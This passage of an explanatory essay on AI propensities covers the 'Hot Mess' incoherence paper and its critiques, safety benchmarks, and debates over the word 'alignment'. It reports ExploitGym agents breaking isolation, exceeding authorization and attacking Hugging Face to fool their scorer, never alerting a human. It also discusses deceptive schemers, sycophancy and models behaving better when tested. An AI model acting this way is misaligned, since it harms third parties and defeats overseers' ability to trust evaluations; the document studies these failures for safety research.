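In a more practical test, the researchers checked whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right. They used 360 questions, each with a passage of text. Half could not be answered from the passage, and the model was supposed to say so. The researchers trained a classifier to predict success from ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 abilities, then added propensity ratings. They scored the classifier by the probability that it would rank a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the ultracrepidarianism ratings raised the average score from about 0.68 to 0.69, and also adding the other three traits brought no further gain on average.

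Romero-Alvarado and colleagues repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks that nobody had designed around a propensity. When the classifier had already trained on questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which is indistinguishable from zero. On benchmarks it had not seen, the gain was 0.019, and predictions improved for 10 of the 12 models. This second gain is statistically convincing but small, and it is indirect evidence because the added ratings describe the questions, not the models. They expect propensities to matter more in long tasks carried out by agents, but they have not yet tested this.

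### A larger set of questions

In October 2026 several of the same researchers extended the method to 28 traits taken from research on people, including risk aversion, the need for power, Machiavellianism and respect for tradition (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*). The rubric for cooperativeness illustrates one level with an AI anaesthesiologist that must decide whether to send a patient's heart rate to the surgeon. Refusing would kill the patient, so only a model with a strong bias against cooperation would refuse.

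GPT-4o wrote 8,376 multiple-choice questions from the rubrics. Each is meant to separate two neighbouring levels of a trait, such as +1 and +2, so its band covers everything from one end of the scale up to a limit. No single question penalises both too much and too little of a trait, but a set of questions can bound a model's level from both sides.

As a check, GPT-5.1 read each question with its rubric and estimated the band without seeing the intended one. Its estimate matched the intended band exactly for 30.5% of the questions and was within one level at both ends for 83.2%. A rater who recognised only the direction of the bias could do better. There are six intended bands, all equally common. Three start at −3 and end at 0, 1 or 2, and the others are their mirror images. A rater who always gave the middle band of the three for the right direction would be exactly right 33% of the time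 and within one level every time. GPT-5.1 did tell the levels apart to some extent, but it did worst on the questions meant to detect a slight bias, whose bands stop at 0, and matched under 9% of those exactly.

Romero and colleagues say that their battery has no ground truth. One language model wrote the questions from the rubrics and another judged them by the same rubrics, so agreement between the two shows only consistency. The number of questions per trait also varies, from 48 to 420. The battery comes without measurements of any AI system, and they have not yet shown that some closely related traits, such as valuing power and needing power, are distinct in a machine. They designed it for models that answer questions, and a model that picks the cooperative option out of three may behave differently as an agent several hours into a job.

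### Systematic and random error

A propensity should show up as the same kind of failure again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate such failures from random ones with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between a system's average result and the correct one. Variance is how widely the individual results scatter around that average. Statisticians usually estimate both by training a model many times, but Hägele and colleagues rerun one model on the same task, as tests of run-to-run consistency do.

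Suppose two agents are each told to spend exactly $100 on advertising. The first spends $102 on half its runs and $114 on the other half. The second spends $90 or $110. Taking error as the average squared distance from $100, they do equally badly:

| Agent | Average spent | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $108 | 64 | 36 | 100 | 36% |
| Second | $100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |

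The employer could improve the first agent by giving it a target $8 lower, which would cut its error to 36 if it kept overspending by the same amount. Changing the target wouldn't help the second agent, but averaging would. If the employer asked each agent for a figure four times and spent the average, the second agent's error would fall to 25, while the first agent's would fall only to 73. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment, but they note that averaging is impractical for agents whose actions can't be undone.

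The experiments date from the summer of 2025, so the models are now old: Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about attitudes that bear on AI risk, such as how a model responds to being disconnected. Most questions had at least 30 runs. On the multiple-choice tests, a model that keeps choosing the same wrong answer has high bias, and one that jumps between answers has high variance.

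In every setting, incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared runs on the same question. Runs that were longer than usual for that question were much more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate. By contrast, giving models a larger reasoning budget made them more accurate and, except for Sonnet 4, slightly less incoherent.

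The results on model size are less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were less incoherent on easy questions but somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the researchers call that last trend noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate each step of a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

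Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex work, the failure is more likely to resemble an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for systems trained towards a badly chosen goal, where they expect greater capability to reduce the other sources of error and leave the bad goal as the main one.

### What the share leaves out

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that a high share of random error doesn't show that the remaining, systematic error is harmless. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost completely incoherent by the “Hot Mess” paper's definition, and RobertM asks why that should mean it won't pursue goals contrary to ours. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the “Hot Mess” paper, replied that this would be a much better position to be in, because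 any wrong goal the model pursued would vary between copies of the model and over time.

The reply is reasonable if the bias is small on every task, but not if it is large on a few. Suppose a model has a purely random error of 0.2 on each of 990 tasks. On ten others it comes across somebody's passwords and misuses them every time, which counts as an error of 1 with no variance. The formula adds up the variance and the total error across all tasks before dividing one by the other, so incoherence is 198/208, or 95%, even though the model behaves completely consistently on the ten tasks that matter most.

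RobertM also argues that bias caused by a lack of ability differs from bias caused by a propensity. The small networks in the imitation experiment had a large bias because they couldn't follow the program, and nobody would call them misaligned. Sohl-Dickstein found the distinction confusing, since a propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, and a lack of ability could cause one. That is a legitimate use of the word, but a risk argument depends on what causes the tendency, as it did with sloppy work. The advertising agent that overspends by $8 would have the same bias whether it added sales tax by mistake or its training had rewarded bigger campaigns.

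Another complaint is that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, models that behave well while hiding a different aim. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the framework counts a schemer as high bias, since it consistently brings about an outcome nobody wanted. This is true once the schemer acts, but until then it gives the right answers and adds no error of either kind, so the share can't reveal it.

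The choice of tasks similarly limits the method. Bias can be measured only against a known right answer, and the open-ended questions about safety had none, so the researchers could report only how much the responses varied. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this restricts what they can measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

The two sides also read the evidence on size differently. RobertM points out that in most experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. With Google's Gemma 3 models, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein counts a clear rise in incoherence with size in two of three settings, but one of those two is the imitation experiment and the other is a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence and coherence. The revised blog post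 calls the relationship "inconsistent". That seems fair, but an inconsistent relationship is not enough to support a forecast about much more capable systems.

Even the result on reasoning length has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short argument may justify only one or two of the options in a multiple-choice question, while a long one could justify any of them. Answers from longer runs would then vary more because of how the questions are built, regardless of the model. Comparing runs on the same question doesn't rule this out. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that incoherence covers at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

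A reply on the paper's behalf conceded that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In ordinary speech, an incoherent agent can't carry a plan through. By the paper's measure, an agent that competently carried out a different harmful plan on every run would also be highly incoherent.

### Inferring motive from an attack

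Investigators of a real incident seldom have a known right answer or a set of independent runs. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises called ExploitGym and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had gone on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave the investigators the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

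According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. They had already worked out how to produce the answer to any of their exercises. But many had been set exercises that turned out to be impossible by the permitted method, and they believed that a scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify answers obtained in any other way. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have got full marks just by submitting the answers. Somebody who knew what the agents did, but not what they believed, would probably have guessed that they wanted to steal the answers.

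METR had AI analysts label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
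| Resetting the program they had been told to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysts judged that the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%.

A wish to pass the test doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts and could benefit only the others, and a few described this in their reasoning as altruistic. They may instead have taken messages on the board as instructions, since one researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That possibility was outside the scope of the investigation.

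The evidence that the agents knew they were exceeding their instructions is stronger. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", and METR found no case of an agent concluding that the attack was part of its task. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering. Such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

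Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. These agents were reading one another's messages, and a single persuasive post could have swayed hundreds of them, so their agreement is much weaker evidence about the model than 533 separate decisions would be. The failure looks almost purely systematic under the bias-variance formula, but the formula requires independent runs. The figure also doesn't show how often an agent that never found the board would have attacked anyone.

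METR acknowledges weaknesses in its evidence on motive. There was far too much text for people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it, and it did not have time to check the labels in the table carefully. The two leading motives were often hard to separate, since an agent might want other agents' records to learn about the scorer. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. METR could not rule out that Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, had misled the investigators on purpose. Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, because a model's stated reason for an action may not be what produced it.

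An experiment would be a better test of the main conclusion. Researchers could put the same agents in the same position, tell some of them truthfully how the scoring works, and see whether those agents still attack. METR could not do this because OpenAI had deactivated the research model after the incident and restricted access to it. The investigation's scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

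## Where arguments fail when the senses are mixed

METR's investigators could describe what the agents did in July 2026 much better than what such agents tend to do. Arguments about AI often ignore this kind of difference and infer one property from another. The five inferences below all do this, though a narrower version of each is sound.

### "It is unreliable, so it is not dangerous"

The premise concerns reliability, but danger can depend on capability alone. For the system described earlier that breaks into a network in 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts is

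1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98

or about 98%.

Independence is the weakest assumption in this calculation. An average success rate of 2% over many networks can arise in quite different ways:

| Where the 2% comes from | Networks breached after 1 attempt each | After 200 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Every network has a 2% chance of falling | 2% | 98% |
| Half have a 4% chance and half are impossible | 2% | 50% |
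| One in 50 always falls and the rest never do | 2% | 2% |

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used 128 mathematics problems to study how differences in success rate between problems affect the results of repeated attempts. On a single problem, doubling the number of attempts squares the chance that they all fail. The average failure rate across all the problems falls much more slowly, because after many attempts most of the remaining failures come from a few problems that the model almost never solves. If the success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, doubling the attempts would only about halve the share of problems still unsolved.

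Tests of agents on ordinary work show both patterns. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that agents passed 19.3% of single runs and passed all five runs in 13.8% of five-run sequences. If runs were independent and tasks equally hard, the second figure would be about 0.03%, so most of the successes came from tasks the agents passed every time. By contrast, in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), models attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each, and Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.9% of them but every time on only 17.6%. On about three quarters of the tasks, it succeeded only some of the time. An attacker with an agent this inconsistent would gain a great deal from retrying.

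Failed attempts can also alert defenders. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success and a 10% chance of alerting defenders, who then lock the attacker out for good. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10), or about 17%. If only 1% of attempts alert defenders, the chance is about 67%.

Finally, the attacker has to recognise a success, which is easy with a break-in but much harder with, say, a plan for a fraud. If a model writes 200 plans and four of them would work, someone who can't tell them apart has a 2% chance of picking a good one. Someone who accepted all the good plans and 5% of the bad ones, then picked from those, would have about a 29% chance. Steven Byrnes points out in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that programs can check a formal mathematical proof perfectly, but nothing comparable exists for law, military strategy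 or running a business.

With a popular model, nobody even has to retry. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, consider n queries, each with its own probability p_i of producing a harmful output, and define the aggregate risk as

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 queries has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 queries, but it will appear about ten times in a million. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate how likely each test query is to produce the behaviour, and extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Their method assumes that real users, including attackers, ask the same kinds of things as the testers, which may be false, especially for attackers.

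Unreliability is reassuring when the attacker gets one try, when failures are costly, or when the harm requires a long series of steps without a mistake. It offers little reassurance if someone can attempt the harm repeatedly. And when the system controls something valuable, such as Lemkin's database, the danger comes from the unreliability itself.

### "It follows instructions, so it is aligned"

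The premise is usually about how a model performed on a test. "Aligned" could mean that the model is trying to do what its operator wants (intent alignment) or that it wants the same things people want, which is a much stronger claim.

A good score alone doesn't establish even the weaker conclusion. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared chat models on two popular tests of how well a model's answers satisfy people. Scores correlated with general capability at 0.79 on MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations, and at 0.62 on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. People prefer competent assistants, so a model can score higher by becoming more skilled, without any change in what it is trying to do.

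The argument is much stronger if an agent obeys in many settings, stops when told to, behaves the same when it has no reason to think anyone is checking, and changes its behaviour when the meaning of the order changes. It would then be reasonable to call the agent intent-aligned with its operator, at least in conditions like those tested.

An AI that reliably follows instructions still might not share its operator's aims. An AI that cared only about owning paperclips could do excellent work for a wage and spend it on paperclips. It would obey for as long as working was its best way to get them. Conversely, an AI that fully shared its operator's aims might disobey an order that it expected the operator to regret.

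There is a good case for making obedience the first target. Nobody has to write down human values before building an obedient system. If the system misunderstands an order, its operator can give another, and a worried operator can tell it to stop. A powerful system acting on slightly wrong values might have no reason to accept correction, and the errors could lead to large losses as it pursued those values further. Obedience is also easier to test, because an evaluator can usually check the result of an instruction.

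The main objection is that an obedient system is only as safe as the person giving the orders. It would serve a thief or a dictator as readily as anyone else, unless someone with higher authority had forbidden the action. Some people think the alternative, matching an AI's values to people's, is easier than it looks because the match doesn't have to be perfect. People's values differ too, and they mostly get along by trading and obeying laws. An AI that would never kill anyone, and that could get what it wanted by working for it, might be safe enough to live with. This depends on people still having something to offer, or some way to enforce the law, once AI systems are much more capable than people.

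### "It can do long research projects, so it must pursue goals robustly"

In a 2024 report, Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett gave a detailed argument for this inference. They had in mind AI that could carry out projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project or curing cancer. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People can specify such a project only by its outcome, because nobody knows the steps in advance.
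2. The project will meet many different obstacles that nobody can foresee.
3. An AI can't have memorised a response to every obstacle, so it must work out responses as it goes, by looking for whatever leads to the outcome.
4. An AI that can do this reliably will behave, at least approximately, as if it were pursuing the outcome.

They also define what it means for a goal to concern outcomes. Let a be the AI's early actions, s the state of the world some time later, and g the AI's goal. The condition is

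I(a ; g | s) ≤ ε

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reveals about another, and ε is a small number. Once someone knows how things turned out, also knowing what the AI did reveals almost nothing more about whether it met its goal. "Cure this patient" fits the definition. "Never lie" doesn't, because whether the AI kept to it depends on what it said along the way.

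The inference goes from a premise about capability to a conclusion about propensity. That is normally a mistake, but this argument partly succeeds because the two are connected here. Someone who gives up at every setback can't finish a three-year project, so being able to finish one implies a tendency to keep going, at least after taking the project on.

An AI's ability to carry out a research project doesn't establish what the AI will pursue, or whether it will pursue anything outside the project. A chess program finds strong moves against any defence but makes no effort to avoid being switched off. One critic thought a research AI could be similar, optimising for good science and indifferent to what happens in the world as a result. A defender of the report answered that an AI capable enough to do the science would be extremely hard to keep within such a narrow domain. Gillen and Barnett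 argue separately that training on behaviour doesn't settle which goals an AI has, because many different goals would have produced the same behaviour in training. They present this as a claim about current methods, not as an impossibility.

Another objection is that a system can be good at solving problems without staying coherent over a long period. ("Coherent" here means organised towards an end, whereas in Hägele and colleagues' paper it meant giving the same answer on every run.) We can imagine a system that answers hard questions in every field but is bad at breaking a new problem down into ones it can already solve. It would be more capable than most people at most tasks and still unable to run a project. Similarly, Google is far more capable than when it had ten employees, but probably less unified in its aims. The usual reply is that AI companies are working hard to build systems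 that can pursue a goal for weeks, so the two abilities are likely to arrive together even if they don't have to.

According to one of the report's critics, Gillen and Barnett had listed proving Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of large-scale novel science. The critic says that AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis and that, as far as anyone can tell, the systems involved did not try to seize control of anything. This is some evidence against the idea that any AI able to do novel science is dangerous.

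It is weaker evidence about research in general. Byrnes divides intellectual progress into generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them, and in mathematics a proof checker can do much of the selecting. A large project may also get much of its persistence from a scaffold that restarts and coordinates thousands of agents, so that no single agent has to pursue a goal for long. That persistence could still be harmful, even if it comes from the scaffold. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked around one obstacle after another to pursue something nobody had asked them for, on exercises far smaller than curing cancer.

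### "Capabilities generalise further than alignment"

Nate Soares's 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem* treats this claim as central to the alignment problem. He expects that some AI will eventually become skilled in situations far beyond those it trained in, but that its good behaviour will not extend as far. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and it gave them general skills that later took them to the Moon. But they never came to care about passing on genes as such, and they invented contraception once they could.

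*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, written at the AI company Goodfire, explains why skill and values might generalise differently. Suppose a model has learned by accident that answers involving logarithms usually start with a 2. If it uses this rule to design a bridge, its calculations will contradict each other, and it can find the fault and stop using the rule. But suppose that training meant to make the model kind has also made it want people to depend on it. Nothing in the world will contradict that desire, and although the model might decide to get rid of it, it would make that decision using the values it already had. Similarly, a badly designed training exercise can still teach general skill, but it teaches the right values only if its designers reward the right things.

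What the claim amounts to depends on what counts as a capability:

| "Capabilities" include | What the claim then amounts to |
|---|---|
| General skills, such as reasoning and forming accurate beliefs | These skills work in more situations than honesty or kindness does |
| Whatever training makes robust | Current training tends to produce robust skills without equally robust motives |
| Knowing what people value | One part of what people call alignment generalises as well as other knowledge |
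| Reliably doing what the user asks | Any failure to obey in a new situation is also a failure of capability, so the claim is false by definition |

A person could accept the second version and reject the first. A system that really was honest might stay honest in every situation, even if current training seldom produces such a system. Quintin Pope, quoted in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, expects alignment techniques mostly to keep working through the jumps in capability that he considers likely. Optimists argue more generally that a model with a robust motive to obey can apply it in many kinds of new situations. Pessimists doubt that the model has that motive, and suspect it has learned something narrower that looked the same in training. The dispute is therefore more about what training instils than about how far it generalises.

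Knowledge of values belongs in its own row because a model can become better at knowing what is right without becoming more inclined to do it. In Ren and colleagues' figures, scores on ETHICS, which tests whether a model can recognise everyday moral considerations, correlated at 0.82 with general capability. But more capable models were also more likely to repeat whatever answer the user preferred.

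The argument from self-correction is the best reason to believe the claim, but it applies only where the system can observe the consequences of its mistakes. A wrong theory in macroeconomics or moral philosophy may never cause an obvious failure. Byrnes thinks people make progress in such fields partly through a sense of which ideas fit together, which can improve with practice, and he considers it an open question how far AI systems will develop the same sense. Skill at proving theorems may therefore generalise much further than good motives do, even if skill at judging philosophical arguments does not.

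### "Safety scores are rising, so systems are getting safer"

This inference treats a score as a measure of what a system tends to do, when the score may mostly reflect what it can do. To find out how often this happens, Ren and colleagues collected the results of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used principal component analysis to find the single combination of scores that best captures the differences between models, and took each model's value on it as its general capability. This measure accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

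| Benchmark or measure (higher is safer) | What it tests | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −0.37 |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

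Around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. A company could therefore advertise a larger model as safety progress without doing any work specifically on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

How closely a measure tracks accuracy can depend as much on its formula as on its topic. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration. The Brier score, which compares a model's confidence with the outcome, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on a knowledge test, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20. Rabanser and colleagues' predictability score is based on the Brier score.

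A safety improvement can still be real when it correlates highly with capability. If stronger models misread fewer instructions, they will delete fewer files by mistake, and their users are safer in that respect. Ren and colleagues accept this, and conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that won't improve as models become more capable. But greater capability also makes a model more useful to someone planning an attack, so better scores on avoiding accidents don't show that total risk has fallen.

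The models in that study are now old, and results from newer ones are mixed. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The models' accuracy, averaged over unsafe and harmless records, had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge. The share of harmless records that they correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16. Whether R-Judge appears to track capability therefore depends on which measure is used.

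R-Judge's official score would also rank a program that always answered "unsafe" above five of the 21 real models. AgentHarm, another of the four, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a botched attempt counts as safe. The safest of 18 models by this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, which came second from last on a hard science test. The score doesn't distinguish the model's refusals from its failures. The same model wrongly flagged 96% of the harmless records in R-Judge.

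Other studies from 2026 also find that capability and safety are partly separate. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that different benchmarks rank models in contradictory ways, and that the designers of several found more capable models easier to attack or more prone to misbehave. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports a more hopeful result, in which training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability by more than growth in capability would have predicted. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, safety scores can then become "optimistic upper bounds" on the model's behaviour in use.

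Even an accurate safety score may be a poor guide to harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied on pass-or-fail rates. They suggest multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse harmful requests by how common such requests are. One older Claude model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. By this formula, about one query in 90,000 is an unrefused request about self-harm, and about one in 110 is an unrefused request for sexual content. (The paper gives a much lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't match its own formula.) These frequencies differ by a factor of about 800, though the refusal rates look fairly similar. The calculation still leaves out severity, and one bad answer about self-harm could easily matter more than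 many unwanted sexual scenes.

Rising scores support the conclusion if they measure a behaviour that matters, if they rise by more than growth in capability would explain, and if the model behaves the same way outside the test. A leaderboard seldom provides evidence for all three.

### Checks that catch these errors

Several simple checks would catch most of these mistakes before anyone has to run a new experiment.

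1. Replace "capable" or "follows instructions" in each premise with a longer phrase, such as "did this at least once with expert help" or "does this in 98% of ordinary jobs". If the phrase changes between the premise and the conclusion, the argument needs another premise to connect them.
2. Work out what a useless system would score. A program that refuses everything, always answers "unsafe" or fails every task shouldn't look safe, and if it does, the test needs harmless cases and a separate count of failed attempts.
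3. Turn rates into expected events. This requires an estimate of how many attempts there will be, whether they are independent, who will notice the failures and how bad each success would be. Yu and colleagues recommend calling a test result an "observed frequency" instead of a probability, since real use may differ from the test.
4. Compare systems of similar ability. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores could differ considerably in safety, depending on which company made them. That is better evidence of a difference in tendencies than a comparison between a weak old model and a strong new one.
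5. Ask what the test leaves out. Only 34% of the benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review specified the risks they did not cover.

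## How technical terms are coined and tested

People who argue about AI for years need short terms that they all use in the same way, because rewording a premise can repair only one argument at a time. They usually narrow an existing word, coin a new one, or tie a word to a test or a legal threshold.

### Narrowing "alignment"

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was studying the risks of advanced AI long before ChatGPT, once called its goal "Friendliness". It later switched to "alignment", and described a smarter-than-human system as aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Arbital, an online encyclopedia that published much of MIRI's thinking, used the word even more broadly, for all research on how to develop advanced AI so that running it has good outcomes in the real world.

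Christiano had been calling his subject "AI control" when, in 2017, Rob Bensinger objected to the name in an email discussion with several people from MIRI. Bensinger suggested "AI alignment" for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the second principal-agent problem, getting an AI to serve the people who build it. (The first is getting those people to serve whoever is paying them.) Christiano adopted the word for an AI that is trying to do what its operator wants. He later thought he had misunderstood what Bensinger intended, so the narrow meaning may be partly accidental.

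When someone says that alignment is the most urgent problem in AI, a listener can't tell whether they mean the word in its broad or narrow sense, and the two claims are very different. A critic of the narrow sense argued that the broad one should have priority because MIRI had used the word first, and in that sense. Christiano answered that MIRI's early definition was much the same as his own and that nearly all the topics listed on Arbital's page were about pointing an AI in the right direction. The critic pointed out that the page also included estimates of how fast an AI might gain capability, which have nothing to do with direction.

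Christiano's argument about prediction was better than the historical one. An AI that predicts the world more accurately will usually produce better outcomes, so on the broad definition, work on better prediction seems to be alignment research. He thought a definition was unusable if it didn't separate alignment from capabilities. The critic was willing to include prediction where a mistake could be catastrophic, and would have called Christiano's concept "motivation" and kept "alignment" for the wider set of problems. Christiano conceded that it is bad to use a definition to settle which research matters most, and said he shouldn't have written a passage that did this.

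AI companies then began using the word in a third sense, to describe chatbots that behave well. In a later forum discussion, one researcher blamed ChatGPT for this. Others traced it to OpenAI's InstructGPT announcement of January 2022, and then to the 2021 paper on Codex.

Grietzer (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's effect on society, counts six problems that somebody or other calls "the alignment problem":

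- preventing AI agents from taking over
- making an AI's reasoning intelligible to people
- making AIs good at solving the problems people give them
- protecting people's ability to run their own lives
- teaching AI agents a human utility function, meaning a numerical description of what people value
- bringing about good long-term outcomes for society

Many mainstream researchers count any progress on the third problem as alignment work, while people who worry about takeover dismiss it as relabeled capabilities research. Grietzer thinks both groups should state how they expect progress on ordinary tasks to affect the risk of takeover, an empirical question they could debate without arguing over what counts as alignment. Grietzer also objects to the singular in "the alignment problem", because it encourages people to look for one solution to problems that may need several.

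### Looking for a second word

"Intent alignment" named the narrow concept but left the rest without a name. In another online discussion, participants tried "outcome alignment" for an AI whose effects on the world are good, whatever it intends. One of them noticed that this term mixed up two distinctions. The first is whether the AI intends something or achieves it, and the second is whether its target is what a person wants it to do or the person's true goals.

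| | What the person wants it to do | The person's true goals |
|---|---|---|
| The AI intends this | Intent alignment | No agreed name |
| The AI achieves this | "Outcome alignment" to one participant | "Outcome alignment" as another understood it |

Suppose a woman asks an AI to book her a flight on Tuesday, forgetting that her meeting has moved to Wednesday evening. An AI that books the flight does what she asked but doesn't serve her goal. An AI that notices the change and tries to book Wednesday's flight, but finds it full, belongs in the empty cell.

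A third participant saw no need for separate columns because a person might want the AI to work out their true goals and pursue those. That works for people who want this, but in OpenAI's example of the angry email, the person may not, and an AI that acts on its own theory of their goals is disregarding what they want it to do.

"Outcome alignment" also has the fault Christiano found in the broad use of "alignment", because a more skilful AI will tend to achieve more of what people want. A participant who had been explaining the term admitted this and suggested comparing only outcomes that are equally hard to achieve. Research that makes harder outcomes possible would then be closer to capabilities work, and research that leads to better outcomes of the same difficulty would be closer to alignment work. For example, if designing a vaccine and designing a new virus took equal skill, making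 an AI more likely to design the vaccine would be alignment work. However, somebody has to judge when two outcomes are equally difficult, and they would have the same problems evaluators have in putting tasks on one scale.

### Sorting research

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that the terms "alignment" and "capabilities" describe AI systems reasonably well but describe research badly. His first reason is that nobody can predict what a discovery will be good for. Darwin's study of barnacles and finches led to principles that govern all life, and a deep insight into neural networks would probably help people make them both safer and more powerful. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard, for example, may regard most current safety work as useless or harmful. Finally, much machine learning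 research only improves performance on one narrow task, and Ngo would call this applications research rather than put it in either group.

An exchange on another forum shows how easily the two groups overlap. A sceptic observed that a chess program's programmers intend it to win, so a version that wins more often seems both more capable and more aligned. The sceptic also cited a 2018 OpenAI proposal to make AI safer by having systems debate each other, which in one experiment also made image classification more accurate. A defender of the distinction replied that faster chips and better training algorithms are clearly capabilities work, not alignment work. The sceptic countered that GPT-4 gives users more of what they want than GPT-3 did, mainly because of more computation. On Christiano's definition, though, GPT-4's better answers show that it succeeds more often but are no evidence that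 it is trying harder to help.

Ngo would look for two traits in research instead of sorting it by its effects. The first is a focus on the worst thing a system might do, whereas most machine learning research tries to improve average performance. The second is an effort to understand a network's cognition rather than how training changes its behaviour. He compares the field to psychology in the 1950s, when many psychologists refused to study anything but behaviour. Readers can identify both traits in a paper without knowing who wrote it. However, the traits are signs of valuable research, not a definition of alignment research. One commenter who liked the approach still thought that a lot of work with such traits would also be useful for capabilities.

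Another commenter proposed a simpler rule, that alignment research is research whose main goal is to make AIs aligned. Ngo objected that this rule would count training the most powerful model in the world as alignment research if someone did it to study the model's safety. He also feared that grants would go to people who expressed the right motives. The commenter replied that funders should judge proposals by how useful the research would be, and that the rule was meant as advice to researchers about what to work on.

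That reply removes much of the disagreement. Researchers know their own motives better than they can predict the consequences of their work, so a definition based on motive suits them when they are choosing a project. A funder or regulator can't observe those motives and has good reason to expect applicants to describe them favourably.

### A definition meant to limit computation

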